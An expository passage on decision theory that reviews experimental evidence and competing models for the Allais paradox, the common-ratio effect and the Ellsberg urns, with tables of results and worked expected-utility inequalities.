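In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested both arguments on 29 people, using imaginary money. Those whose choices fitted the theory read an argument in Allais's style, and those whose choices violated it read one in Savage's style. When all 29 chose again, 17 took A and D. In a second experiment, new subjects read and rated the arguments before choosing. According to Mongin, they tended to rate Allais's argument higher but then chose as Savage would have advised. Slovic and Tversky did not know how to reconcile the two results.

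Researchers re-ran the first experiment in 2023 with 147 subjects, real money and a version in which 75 of the 100 tickets were shared. Before reading any arguments, 41% of the subjects broke the sure-thing principle. The violations split fairly evenly between the Allais pattern (the safe option first, the risky one second) and the reverse pattern (the risky option first, the safe one second). After reading them, about 41% still broke the principle, but 50 people now showed the Allais pattern and only 11 the reverse.

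These totals slightly overstate how persuasive Allais's argument was. It moved 31 of the 87 people who read it to the Allais pattern, or 36%. Savage's argument moved 16 people from the Allais pattern to consistent choices, and since at most 42 people had started with that pattern, this is at least 38%. So the two arguments were about equally persuasive, and Allais's changed more people's choices because more people read it. Most of those who had started with the reverse pattern gave it up, perhaps because nobody has a good argument for it. The results suggest that many people accept whichever argument they have just read, but they do not support the view that the Allais pattern disappears once people understand the axiom.

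### When the pattern appears

Allais sent out a questionnaire in 1952, and 46% of the 101 replies he analysed violated expected utility theory on this problem. He had chosen the respondents himself and did not publish the figure until 1979. Many better experiments followed. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 of them from 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is "a fragile empirical finding".

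They count both the Allais pattern and the reverse pattern. This matters because careless choices produce some of each, so a theory of the paradox mainly has to explain why one is more common than the other. Their manuscript, which covers 83 experiments and 9,152 pairs of choices, estimates how much each feature of an experiment adds to the share of people showing the Allais pattern:

- Size of payoffs: a tenfold increase in the top prize adds about 11 percentage points if the prizes are real and 4 if they are imaginary. No experiment paid out more than about $1,700 in 2010 dollars, so everything known about millions comes from imaginary ones.
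- Reality of payoffs: imaginary prizes add about 10 points, but this estimate is not statistically significant once the analysis allows for similarities between experiments from the same article.
- Distance between prizes: raising the middle prize by a tenth of the top prize adds about 2 points.
- Presentation: a plain list of payoffs and probabilities adds about 13 points, compared with a lottery in stages or a description in frequencies.

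How common the reverse pattern is depends on how the risky option divides the probability. B moves 11 percentage points away from the middle prize, 10 to the top prize and 1 to the zero payoff. In designs that divide the probability evenly, the reverse pattern is often the more common one.

Individual experiments show how large these effects can be. John Conlisk tested the original problem and a three-stage version. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller gave a representative sample of the Dutch population the same odds with different stakes. Chinn-Ping Fan moved the middle prize, and Chris Starmer divided the probability evenly. The figures are from the manuscript by Blavatskyy and colleagues, with prizes in 2010 dollars.

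| Experiment | Top prize | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, original problem | $8.8 million, imaginary | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, in three stages | $8.8 million, imaginary | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Huck and Müller | $5.7 million, imaginary | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Huck and Müller | $28, imaginary | 15.4% | 5.8% |
| Huck and Müller | $28, real | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Fan, middle prize 0.2 of top | $6, real | 4.0% | 7.4% |
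| Fan, middle prize 0.9 of top | $6, real | 27.2% | 10.4% |
| Starmer, even division | $17, real | 8.9% | 27.4% |

In Huck and Müller's experiment, the size of the prizes mattered much more than whether they were real. When they tested students in a laboratory with small prizes, only 5% to 8% violated the theory in either direction.

*The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* calls the paradox real and robust, at least for a standard presentation of large money gains. The reanalysis supports this for those conditions. The disagreement is over how much weight a theory of choice should give to those conditions, since few people face a choice between a sure million and a gamble on five million.

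Blavatskyy and his co-authors suggest that much of the pattern comes from the difficulty of the comparison. Probabilities of 0.10 and 0.11 look so similar that people may ignore the difference and choose the larger prize, whereas they notice the difference between 0.1 and 0.2. This explanation does not involve emotion, and it fits the finding that breaking the lottery into stages weakens the pattern. It does not explain why the stakes matter, because the probabilities are equally similar whether the prize is $5 or $5 million.

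### Probability weighting

The main alternative to an emotional explanation is prospect theory's probability weighting. Kahneman and Tversky attributed the Allais pattern to a certainty effect, a tendency to give too much weight to outcomes that are certain compared with outcomes that are only probable. In the later version of their theory, a function w turns each probability into a weight, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. The top prize gets the weight of its own probability. Each smaller prize gets the weight of the chance of winning at least that much, minus the weight of the chance of winning more.

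B offers a 0.10 chance of 5 million and a 0.99 chance of at least 1 million. With u(0) = 0, its value is

w(0.10)u(5) + [w(0.99) − w(0.10)]u(1)

A is worth u(1), so a person prefers A to B if

[1 − w(0.99) + w(0.10)]u(1) > w(0.10)u(5)

The same person prefers D to C if

w(0.10)u(5) > w(0.11)u(1)

Some value of u(5) satisfies both inequalities only if 1 − w(0.99) + w(0.10) is larger than w(0.11), that is, if

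1 − w(0.99) > w(0.11) − w(0.10)

So the fall from certainty to 99% must matter more than the fall from 11% to 10%. If people weight outcomes by their stated probabilities, both falls count as 0.01 and the contradiction returns.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated a typical weighting curve in 1992, w(p) = p^0.61 / [p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61]^(1/0.61). This curve gives 0.088 for the left side of the condition and 0.009 for the right, so the condition holds easily. But the condition is not sufficient, because with these weights a person takes A and D only if u(5) is between about 1.05 and 1.47 times u(1). Tversky and Kahneman's typical utility function, the payoff to the power 0.88, makes u(5) about 4.1 times u(1), so a person with that function and these weights takes B.

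A utility function that flattens faster solves this problem and also explains why the stakes matter. Suppose someone with $20,000 has Bernoulli's logarithmic utility. For prizes of $1 million and $5 million, the ratio of the utilities is 1.41, which is inside the range, so this person takes A and D. For prizes of $1 and $5, the ratio is almost exactly 5, so they take B and D, as the theory allows. Probability weighting can therefore explain why the pattern appears with millions and weakens with small sums, provided it is combined with a utility function that flattens fast enough.

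The theory does not explain the reverse pattern well. In Starmer's design, the condition for the Allais pattern becomes 1 − w(0.9) > w(0.2) − w(0.1), and the 1992 curve gives 0.288 for the left side and 0.075 for the right. With these weights nobody should show the reverse pattern, yet it was three times as common as the Allais pattern. Careless errors could produce some reverse patterns, but the theory would still need to explain why most of the errors went in that direction.

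### The attraction account's numbers

Yukalov and Yukalova apply the formula p = f + q to the same two choices, with β = 0 and money as its own utility. The expected utilities of A and B are 1 and 1.39, so the utility factors are 1/2.39 = 0.418 and 0.582. On usefulness alone, most people would take B. The lottery qualities are

- A: 30
- B: 5 × 30^0.10 + 30^0.89 = 7.0 + 20.6 ≈ 27.7

A is more attractive and gains 0.25, so the account predicts that emotion will reverse the majority, with 67% taking A and 33% taking B.

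In the second pair, D has an expected utility of 0.5 and C has 0.11, which gives utility factors of 0.82 and 0.18. D also has the higher quality, 7.03 against 1.45. Adding 0.25 to D's utility factor for its higher quality gives 1.07, which is capped at 1, so the model predicts that everybody will take D. The two predicted majorities are for A and D, as Allais expected, and Yukalov and Yukalova conclude that the paradox is resolved.

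The account predicts the share of people who choose each option, and these shares determine by how much the Allais pattern should outnumber the reverse. The share choosing A plus the share choosing D, minus 100%, equals the share showing the Allais pattern minus the share showing the reverse. For Allais's own numbers, the predicted difference is 67 + 100 − 100 = 67 percentage points. Expected utility theory predicts a difference of 0.

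| Experiment | Predicted excess | Observed excess |
|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky, 1979 | 50 | 65 |
| Conlisk, original problem | 67 | 37 |
| Huck and Müller, imaginary millions | 67 | 18 |
| Huck and Müller, real, up to $28 | 67 | 11 |
| Fan, middle prize 0.2 of top | 67 | −3 |
| Fan, middle prize 0.9 of top | 50 | 17 |
| Starmer, even division | 54 | −19 |

The predicted direction is right in five of the seven rows, but the predicted size is usually far off, and in five rows expected utility theory's prediction of 0 is closer. The rows show how much the result varies, not its average. But even among the experiments in the reanalysis that used imaginary millions, Allais's probabilities and a plain list, the excess ranged from 18 to 58 points, below the predicted 67.

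Emotion accounts for only part of the predicted excess. Without it, the shares would equal the utility factors, 42% for A and 82% for D, and the Allais pattern would still be 24 points more common than the reverse. People who each maximised expected utility would show no excess. So the supposedly rational part of the formula already violates the independence axiom.

This also affects Yukalov and Yukalova's conclusion about discussion. In their network simulation of the choice between A and B, the share of long-memory agents taking A usually falls from 67% to 42%, and they conclude that exchanging information eliminates the paradox for such agents. The majorities become consistent, but the 24 points remain. When Herbert Moskowitz let subjects discuss the arguments with one another in 1974, their choices moved towards expected utility theory, though a significant proportion kept to the Allais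 pattern.

### How sensitive the prediction is

The predicted majorities depend on the prizes in an odd way. Suppose the top prize is y times the middle prize. A is more attractive than B only if

30 > y × 30^0.10 + 30^0.89

which means that y must be below about 6.66. D is more attractive than C only if y × 30^0.10 > 30^0.11, so y must be above 30^0.01, or about 1.035. Between these limits the account predicts the Allais pattern. At each limit half the population changes its mind at once. If the top prize rises from 6.6 to 6.7 million, the predicted share taking the sure million falls from 64% to 14%. If it falls from 1.04 to 1.03 million, the predicted share taking D drops from 74% to 23%.

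The experiments in the reanalysis do not test the upper limit, because none has a top prize much more than five times the middle one. They do test the prediction within the limits. As the middle prize rises from 0.3 of the top prize to 0.5 and then 0.9, the predicted excess falls from 70 points to 62 and then 50. In the experiments, the Allais pattern instead becomes more common as the middle prize gets closer to the top, and in Fan's experiment the excess rose from −3 to 17.

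The prediction depends on the base of 30 as much as on the prizes. If the base were below about 23.4, B would have the higher quality, and the account would predict that only 17% take the sure million. The base of 30 assumes that people switch to the bigger prize at a tenfold scaling and that "highly certain" means a probability of 0.75. If people switched at a sevenfold scaling, the base would be about 21. Defining "highly certain" as 0.82 would also put the base below 23.4. Neither the tenfold scaling nor the 0.75 comes from a measurement precise enough to rule out these alternatives.

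The prediction can also depend on how the lottery is written. The formula for quality adds up over payoffs, and A has only one, which gives it a quality of 30. But if a person evaluates the ticket table as it stands, A consists of an 11% chance of a million and an 89% chance of a million, and its quality is 1.45 + 20.6 ≈ 22.1. B then becomes more attractive, and the prediction for A drops to 17%. This reading would help the account explain why the pattern weakens when experimenters break the lottery into stages. However, Yukalov and Yukalova do not propose it, and it would make the quality of a lottery depend on its wording.

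The account's biggest difficulty here is the size of the stakes, since with linear utility it predicts the same choices for $5 as for $5 million. Huck and Müller kept the odds and the ratio of the prizes the same but cut the hypothetical prizes from millions to small sums. The Allais pattern fell from 34% to 15% overall, and from 29% to 5% among students.

Yukalov and Yukalova can reply that they chose linear utility only for simplicity and that their theory allows any other function. But the usual alternative, utility that flattens as amounts grow, fits worse, because it predicts a slightly weaker paradox at high stakes, where experiments find a stronger one. With u(0) = 0, only the ratio of u(5) to u(1) enters the formulas. With flattening utility, this ratio is about 5 for small sums and closer to 1 for millions. Every ratio between 1.035 and 6.66 still gives the Allais pattern, but for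 the person with $20,000 and logarithmic utility, the predicted excess falls from 67 points for a few dollars to 55 points for millions. Raising β with linear utility also predicts a weaker paradox at high stakes, because larger stakes then push the utility factor towards B.

For the pattern to fade at low stakes, u(5) would have to be more than 6.66 times u(1) for small amounts. Some people may see a dollar as hardly worth having and five dollars as worth a gamble, but this would need separate evidence. Letting the attraction factor grow with the stakes would be more natural, since losing a certain million is surely more upsetting than losing a certain dollar. The quarter law rules this out because it does not depend on the size of the prize.

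## The common-ratio effect

In 1953 Allais also published a problem in which the second choice reduces both winning chances in the first by the same factor. A person first chooses between 100 million francs for certain and a 98% chance of 500 million, and then between a 1% chance of 100 million and a 0.98% chance of 500 million. Allais thought that a person could reasonably take the sure sum in the first choice and the chance at the larger prize in the second.

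The best-known version comes from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper. The payoffs were imaginary sums in Israeli pounds, and 3,000 was about a family's monthly income. The first choice is between

- A: {3000, 1}
- B: {4000, 0.80 | 0, 0.20}

and the second is between

- C: {3000, 0.25 | 0, 0.75}
- D: {4000, 0.20 | 0, 0.80}

Of 95 people, 80% chose A and 65% chose D, so at least 45% chose both. The exact share is unknown because the raw data are lost.

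To see the violation, set u(0) to 0. Choosing A over B requires

u(3000) > 0.8u(4000)

and choosing D over C requires

0.20u(4000) > 0.25u(3000)

Dividing the second inequality by 0.25 gives 0.8u(4000) > u(3000), which contradicts the first. The choices directly violate the independence axiom, because C is a one-quarter chance of A and otherwise nothing, and D is a one-quarter chance of B and otherwise nothing. In Machina's triangle, the step from A to B is 0.20 across and 0.80 up, and the step from C to D is 0.05 across and 0.20 up. The slopes are equal, but C and D are only a quarter as far apart as A and B.

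The common-ratio effect can occur without a sure option, so the appeal of certainty, which Kahneman and Tversky used to explain the choice of A, cannot fully explain it. In another of their problems, 86% preferred a 90% chance of 3,000 to a 45% chance of 6,000. When Kahneman and Tversky divided both chances by 450, 73% preferred a 0.1% chance of 6,000 to a 0.2% chance of 3,000. A full explanation has to account for why people become less cautious as all the chances shrink. Probability weighting can do this if people see 20% and 25% as more alike than 80% and 100%.

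### The same choices with losses

Kahneman and Tversky also turned the payoffs into losses, and both majority preferences reversed. When the choice was between a sure loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% chose the gamble. When it was between a 25% chance of losing 3,000 and a 20% chance of losing 4,000, 58% chose the first. Kahneman and Tversky called this reversal the reflection effect.

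The two loss choices also contradict each other. The first requires 0.8u(−4000) > u(−3000), and the second, after division by 0.25, requires u(−3000) > 0.8u(−4000). But the evidence for the second majority is weak. If all 95 people had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least as uneven as 58% to 42% would have occurred about 15% of the time.

A general dislike of uncertainty would make people accept the sure loss, so it does not easily explain why 92% rejected it. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that certainty makes gains more desirable and losses more aversive. An emotional explanation therefore needs a feeling that draws people to sure gains and away from sure losses, such as dread of a loss they cannot escape.

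### When the effect appears

Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, reanalysed 143 experimental designs from 39 articles, with 14,909 pairs of choices. The common-ratio pattern of A and D was significantly more common than the reverse pattern of B and C in 85 designs (59%). There was no clear difference in 43 designs, and the reverse pattern was more common in 15. The effect appears more consistently than the Allais pattern, which their companion study found in 38 of 81 designs (47%).

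The scaling factor, the number that multiplies the chances in the first choice to give those in the second, has the strongest influence on the share of people who show the common-ratio pattern. It is 0.25 in Kahneman and Tversky's problem and 0.01 in Allais's. Each reduction of 0.1 in the factor raises that share by about 5 percentage points.

A plain list of payoffs and probabilities also adds about 21 points to the effect, compared with a description in frequencies or a lottery in stages. In an experiment by Paul Carlin with imaginary prizes of $3,000 and $4,000, 40% showed the pattern with a plain list, 29% with frequencies and 22% with stages. Kahneman and Tversky had earlier seen something similar with a game that had a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing. People chose in advance between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000 in case the game went on. The overall odds are the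 same as those of C and D, but 78% chose the 3,000.

The pattern also becomes more common as the middle prize approaches the top one. In one of Blavatskyy's own experiments, 93 people chose between a sure sum and a 75% chance of $40. They also chose between a one-third chance of the same sum and a 25% chance of $40. When the sum was $35, 14 people showed the common-ratio pattern and 6 showed the reverse. When it was $20, 12 showed the common-ratio pattern and 36 showed the reverse.

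The effect of the stakes is less clear. With imaginary prizes, a tenfold increase in the top prize adds between 2 and 3 points. With real prizes, the same increase subtracts about 12 points, but that estimate is not statistically significant once the analysis allows for similarities between experiments in the same country. The Allais pattern became more common as real prizes grew, so the size of the stakes does not affect the two violations in the same way.

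### How random error can imitate the effect

People often choose differently when they face the same pair of lotteries twice. Suppose someone follows expected utility theory, with u(4000) = 1 and u(3000) = 0.9, but makes a random error in valuing each lottery. The expected utilities of A and B are 0.9 and 0.8, a gap of 0.1, while those of C and D are 0.225 and 0.2, a gap of 0.025. If the difference between the two errors is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, this person chooses A over B 84% of the time but C over D only 60% of the time.

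If the errors in the two choices are independent, the person shows the common-ratio pattern 34% of the time and the reverse pattern about 10% of the time. An experimenter comparing these figures would conclude that the person violates the independence axiom, although the underlying preference is for A and C.

Error can also produce an apparent reverse effect. A person who prefers B and D will make more mistakes in the second choice, choosing C too often. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the prizes. Most experiments have used a sure sum between 75% and 100% of the gamble's expected payoff. Many people prefer the sure sum in that range, so the bias tends to favour the common-ratio effect.

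Graham Loomes and others had already pointed out this problem. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* that existing choice experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether people have a common-ratio preference at all.

The problem is worse when people's preferences differ. In a draft appendix to the same paper, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2022) describe a population in which two-thirds prefer A and C and one-third prefer B and D. Those who prefer A and C always choose A but pick at random between C and D, while the rest always choose B and D. Then 67% choose A and 67% choose D, although nobody has inconsistent preferences.

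Error alone could even explain Kahneman and Tversky's result, in which 80% chose A and 35% chose C. If error rates can be higher in either choice and can differ between types of people, 80% for A is compatible with as little as 30% for C. If everybody makes at least as many mistakes in the second choice as in the first, the minimum for C is 40%. The observed 35% is lower, but chance could easily produce a gap of 5 points in a sample of 95.

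### Asking for values instead of choices

To avoid this bias, McGranaghan and colleagues asked people to state amounts of money. In the first task, a person names the sure sum, m₁, that is as good as an 80% chance of 4,000. In the second, the person names the sum, m₂, for which a 25% chance is as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. Under expected utility theory m₁ and m₂ must be equal, because u(m₁) = 0.8u(4000) and 0.25u(m₂) = 0.20u(4000). Someone with a common-ratio preference gives a higher m₂ than m₁.

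Errors still affect the answers, but if they average out to zero in both tasks, the average difference between m₁ and m₂ should also be zero. In an online experiment with 900 participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic common-ratio preference. They also gave the same people paired choices and showed that errors can produce the effect in people with no such preference.

The method assumes that errors act on the stated sums in the same way in both tasks. If errors instead act on utility, and utility flattens as money grows, an upward error adds more money to an answer than an equal downward error removes, so larger errors raise the average answer. Equal errors in the utility of a lottery have four times the effect on u(m) in the second task, because the 25% chance multiplies u(m₂) by a quarter. This raises the average m₂ and creates a false common-ratio effect. McGranaghan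 and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but it cannot explain why they found no effect, because it would push their results towards showing one.

They also tested whether half of people give a higher m₂ than m₁. This test works even if errors act on utility, but it requires the errors in the two tasks to be jointly symmetric, meaning that any pair of errors is as likely as the same pair with both signs reversed.

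Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, prove that without such restrictions the tests can give almost any result. For a person with square-root utility, an 80% chance of $30 is worth $19.20. With suitable errors, this person's average answer in each task could be anywhere between $19.20 and $38.40, whatever it is in the other tasks. The top of that range is more than the lottery can pay, so the proof includes errors that no sensible experiment would record. The proof shows that the valuation tests depend on assumptions about error, but not that those assumptions failed in the experiment.

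### Majorities and repeated choices

Echenique and Tserenjigmid also question the model of error behind the criticism of paired choices. If the value of each lottery fluctuates independently, a person will sometimes prefer a 24% chance of $10 to a 25% chance of $10. It may be more natural to assume instead that the person's utility for money fluctuates. Then on every occasion the person ranks lotteries by expected utility, using some utility function u. Any u that favours A also favours C, so people should choose A and C equally often, and a difference would be evidence against expected utility theory.

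They recommend a stricter test for researchers who do not want to choose between these models. It counts an effect only if the majority switches from the safe option to the risky one. In the example with u(3000) = 0.9, error lowers the safe share from 84% to 60% but can never push it below half. Kahneman and Tversky's result passes the test, as do 41% of the 143 designs in the reanalysis. Another 7% show the reverse effect. In the choices from McGranaghan and colleagues' 2024 experiment, the test finds the common-ratio effect in 10% of the designs and the reverse effect in another 10%.

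Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute the lower figure partly to the choice of prizes and odds. They calculated what a hypothetical person who follows prospect theory would choose for 3,645 combinations of prizes, probabilities and scaling factors. Only 383 produced a common-ratio reversal, and in all of these the sure sum was between 80% and 120% of the gamble's expected payoff. An experiment with arbitrary prizes would therefore often miss the effect in people who are prone to it.

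The majority test also has a weakness, because it treats a group as if it were one person. In the mixed-population example, 67% choose A and 67% choose D, so the test detects an effect that nobody has. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a criterion loose enough to allow for every such mixture would almost never reject expected utility theory. In 10,000 simulated experiments with people who follow prospect theory and make errors, the loose criterion rejected expected utility theory 3 times and the majority test rejected it 9,727 times.

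Repeating the same choices with the same people avoids the problem of mixed groups. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, gave 115 students in Zurich each pair of lotteries 11 times, for real money, and timed their answers. People usually choose faster when their preference is stronger, so the times carry information that the choices alone do not. Write p(A) for the share of the 11 trials in which a student chose A, and F_A(t) for the share of those choices made within time t. The student has a revealed preference for A over B if

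p(A)F_A(t) − p(B)F_B(t) ≥ 0 for every t

In words, the condition is that by any given response time, the student has chosen A at least as often as B. If it holds, every model that fits the student's data, within a broad class, gives A a higher utility than B, whatever the shape of the error distribution. Models in this class assume that the errors average zero and that stronger preferences lead to faster choices. The method gives no answer when the condition fails, but it gave one in about 90% of cases.

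When students chose between 16 francs for certain and an 80% chance of 21 francs, only 9% of those with revealed preferences favoured the gamble. When the chances were divided by four, to 25% and 20%, 61% favoured the 21-franc option. The share rose from 12% to 65% in a second problem and from 14% to 52% in a third. These results are the best evidence that many individuals have a common-ratio preference, although all three problems used odds close to Kahneman and Tversky's.

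### Upside potential

In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) used the valuation method to test a wider range of odds, asking 2,102 online participants about 20 combinations of winning chance and scaling factor. In each task, the smaller prize was fixed and participants said how large the top prize would have to be for the two lotteries to be equally good. On average, the common-ratio effect grew as the scaling factor fell, and it disappeared at factors of 0.5 and 0.8. The same method had shown no systematic preference in 2024, but here it showed one at small factors, including 0.1, which the earlier experiment had not tested.

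The experiment also linked the common-ratio problem to the Allais problem, by adding a lottery that mixes the sure sum with the gamble. For a sure $15, a winning chance of 50% and a scaling factor of 0.2, the average answers were:

| Safer option | Equally good riskier option |
|---|---|
| $15 for certain | {$38, 0.5 \| $0, 0.5} |
| {$15, 0.2 \| $0, 0.8} | {$33, 0.1 \| $0, 0.9} |
| $15 for certain | {$29, 0.1 \| $15, 0.8 \| $0, 0.1} |

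Expected utility theory requires the same top prize in all three rows. The first two rows form a common-ratio problem, and the lower figure in the second row means that people took risks more readily when the chances were small. The last two rows form an Allais problem, in which people took risks more readily when the safe option was certain, the reverse of the Allais pattern. People also preferred the mixture of the sure sum and the gamble to either one alone. Prospect theory with the usual weighting functions does not allow this combination of results, and neither do the other leading alternatives that McGranaghan and colleagues examined.

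They therefore proposed a model in which people care about a lottery's "upside potential". It adds a second term to expected utility:

U(L) = Σ p(x)u(x) + P × Σ p(x)v(x)

P is the total probability of winning anything, v is a second function that values the winnings, and the second sum covers only the winning payoffs. Multiplying all the winning chances by r multiplies the expected-utility term by r but the second term by r², because the second term multiplies two probabilities together. If people's caution comes from the second term, it weakens as the chances shrink.

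Kahneman and Tversky's problem shows how this works. Take u(x) = x and v(x) = kx, where k measures how much the person cares about upside potential. Then A beats B if

3000(1 + k) > 3200(1 + 0.8k)

which requires k to be above about 0.45. D beats C if

800(1 + 0.2k) > 750(1 + 0.25k)

which requires k to be below about 1.82. Everyone in between shows the common-ratio pattern. At other scaling factors, a person switches to the larger prize when r falls below about 0.45/k. Since people differ in k, the share choosing the larger prize should rise gradually as the chances shrink.

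McGranaghan and colleagues devised the model after seeing the results, and they present it as tentative. It allows 7 of the 13 possible transitive patterns of preference, and they estimate that these 7 cover 81% of the preferences in their data. But it does not easily fit Kahneman and Tversky's other problem, in which people preferred a 90% chance of 3,000 to a 45% chance of 6,000 but chose the larger prize when the chances were tiny. The expected payoffs are equal within each pair, so with u(x) = x and v(x) = kx only the second term matters, and it always favours the safer option. The model can fit the reversal only if u gets steeper as money grows, contrary to the usual assumption.

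The extra term rewards the chance of winning something, so it could represent a dread of ending up with nothing. But the experiment measured valuations and choices, not whether the participants felt such dread.

### The attraction account's sudden switch

In Yukalov's account, the expected utilities of A and B are 3,000 and 3,200, which give utility factors of 0.484 and 0.516. The expected utilities of C and D are 750 and 800, which give the same utility factors because the scaling factor cancels. Without emotion, the account therefore predicts no common-ratio effect. The utility factors alone produced part of the pattern in the Allais problem, but here the attraction factor has to produce all of it.

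With payoffs in thousands, the lottery qualities are

- A: 3 × 30 = 90
- B: 4 × 30^0.80 ≈ 60.8
- C: 3 × 30^0.25 ≈ 7.02
- D: 4 × 30^0.20 ≈ 7.90

A and D are the more attractive options and gain 0.25 each. For losses, the qualities and the utility factors both change order, as in the example of losing $3 or $4.

| Majority choice | Predicted share | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 3,000 for certain | 73% | 80% |
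| Gain 4,000 with a 20% chance | 77% | 65% |
| Lose 4,000 with an 80% chance | 73% | 92% |
| Lose 3,000 with a 25% chance | 77% | 58% |

The account predicts all four majorities correctly with any base between about 4.2 and 315, whereas its Allais prediction failed if the base fell from 30 to 23. It also handles the problem that is difficult for the upside-potential model. It predicts that 75% will take the 90% chance of 3,000 and that 75% will take the 0.1% chance of 6,000. The observed shares were 86% and 73%.

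The account's predictions for losses always exactly mirror its predictions for gains, so they add no independent information about it. The observed shares did not mirror each other exactly. In the first choice the majority was 80% for gains and 92% for losses, and in the second it was 65% for gains and 58% for losses.

A harder test is what happens between the two choices. If r is the scaling factor, the safer lottery has a higher quality when

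3 × 30^r > 4 × 30^(0.8r)

Dividing both sides by 3 × 30^(0.8r) gives 30^(0.2r) > 4/3, so r must be above ln(4/3) / (0.2 ln 30) ≈ 0.42. The predicted share choosing the larger prize is 27% for every r above this point and 77% for every r below it. Half the population should therefore switch to the larger prize as the chance of winning 3,000 falls from 43% to 42%.

Jonathan Leland and colleagues tested the range on both sides of this point. They offered 137 students a choice between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $40, for real money, and scaled down the chances by four different factors. The prizes have the same ratio as in Kahneman and Tversky's problem, so the predictions are the same. One layout listed each lottery compactly, and the other lined up the probabilities of the two lotteries to show their shared parts. The shares come from the counts that Blavatskyy and colleagues tabulate.

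| Scaling factor | Predicted share for larger prize | Observed, compact layout | Observed, aligned layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 7% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 27% | 21% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 32% | 7% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 45% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 69% | 32% |

In the compact layout, the share rises steadily, with no sign of a jump near 0.42. The prediction is furthest off at 0.25, the factor in Kahneman and Tversky's own problem. In the aligned layout, most people still choose the safer option even at 0.05. The formula for quality cannot explain the difference between the layouts, because the payoffs and probabilities are the same in both.

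Kahneman and Tversky's result is also a strong case of the effect. The share choosing A exceeded the share choosing C by 45 percentage points, close to the 50 that the account predicts. McGranaghan and colleagues calculate an average difference of 30 points across the 48 reanalyzed designs that used the same probabilities.

Yukalov could smooth the step by letting the base of 30 vary between people, so that people switch at different factors. He could also let the attraction factor grow with the gap between the two qualities, which is large for A and B but tiny for C and D. Either change would fit the gradual rise better, but researchers would have to estimate from choices what is now a fixed number.

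The account does worse when the top prize is several times the sure sum. Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson offered 18 people a hypothetical choice between a sure million dollars and an 80% chance of five million, and 14 took the million. Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti raised the chance of the five million to 90%, and 67% of their 180 participants took the million. With money as utility, the gamble has a quality of 76 in the first study and 107 in the second, against 30 for the sure sum. The gamble's utility factor is about 0.8, so the account predicts that everybody gambles.

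A utility function that flattens fast enough would reverse the order of the qualities. The utility of five million would have to be less than about twice that of one million in the first experiment, and less than 1.4 times in the second. Allais's original problem requires an even flatter function because the gamble has a 98% chance of success. The utility of 500 million francs would have to be less than 1.07 times that of 100 million. If utility equals money, the account predicts that everybody chooses the 500 million in both of Allais's choices, so it does not predict the reversal he described.

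## The Ellsberg urns

In the Allais and common-ratio problems, people know every probability. In 1961, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Daniel Ellsberg asked what people do when they don't know some of the probabilities. He described two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The other holds red and black balls in a proportion unknown to the chooser, with anything from 0 to 100 red. The chooser bets on a colour and wins $100 if a ball drawn at random has that colour.

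Most people do not care whether they bet on red or black within either urn. But when the bet is on red, most prefer to draw from the known urn, and when it is on black, most prefer the known urn again. Let p be the probability that such a person gives to red in the unknown urn. The first preference requires

0.5u(100) + 0.5u(0) > pu(100) + (1 − p)u(0)

which means that p is below 0.5. The second requires 1 − p to be below 0.5, so that p is above 0.5. No p meets both conditions. A person who prefers the unknown urn for both colours runs into the same contradiction, and Ellsberg found a small minority who did.

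Every bet in the Ellsberg problem has the same two payoffs, so the utility function does not matter, and no set of probabilities fits the choices. In the Allais problem, by contrast, the probabilities are fixed and no utility function fits the choices. Ellsberg called the lack of information about the odds "ambiguity", and economists call the preference for the urn with known odds "ambiguity aversion".

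John Maynard Keynes had described the same pair of urns in *A Treatise on Probability* in 1921. He thought the chance of drawing either colour was one half in both urns, but that the evidence for this figure carried more weight when the proportions were known. The economist Frank Knight made the same comparison that year and concluded that someone who did not know the proportions would have to act as if the chances were equal. Ellsberg came across Knight's passage only after he had begun asking people about the urns, and he noted that their answers contradicted Knight's conclusion.

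Ellsberg's other problem uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The chooser compares the first two bets below and then the last two.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People often choose "red" over "black" and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, the first choice requires r > b. The second requires b + y > r + y, so b > r, which contradicts the first. The problem tests Savage's postulate directly because the two pairs of bets differ only in what yellow pays, and yellow pays the same on both bets within each pair. Both popular bets have known odds, one third for "red" and two thirds for "black or yellow".

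### Whether the choice is a mistake

Ellsberg gathered his answers informally, many of them from leading theorists. The economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson followed the axioms. Jacob Marschak, who had helped to formulate the independence axiom, violated them cheerfully, while the statistician Howard Raiffa violated them but felt guilty. Savage wanted to keep choices that violated his own postulate, although he had corrected his answers to the Allais problem. Ellsberg wrote that he had been reluctant to test Savage again.

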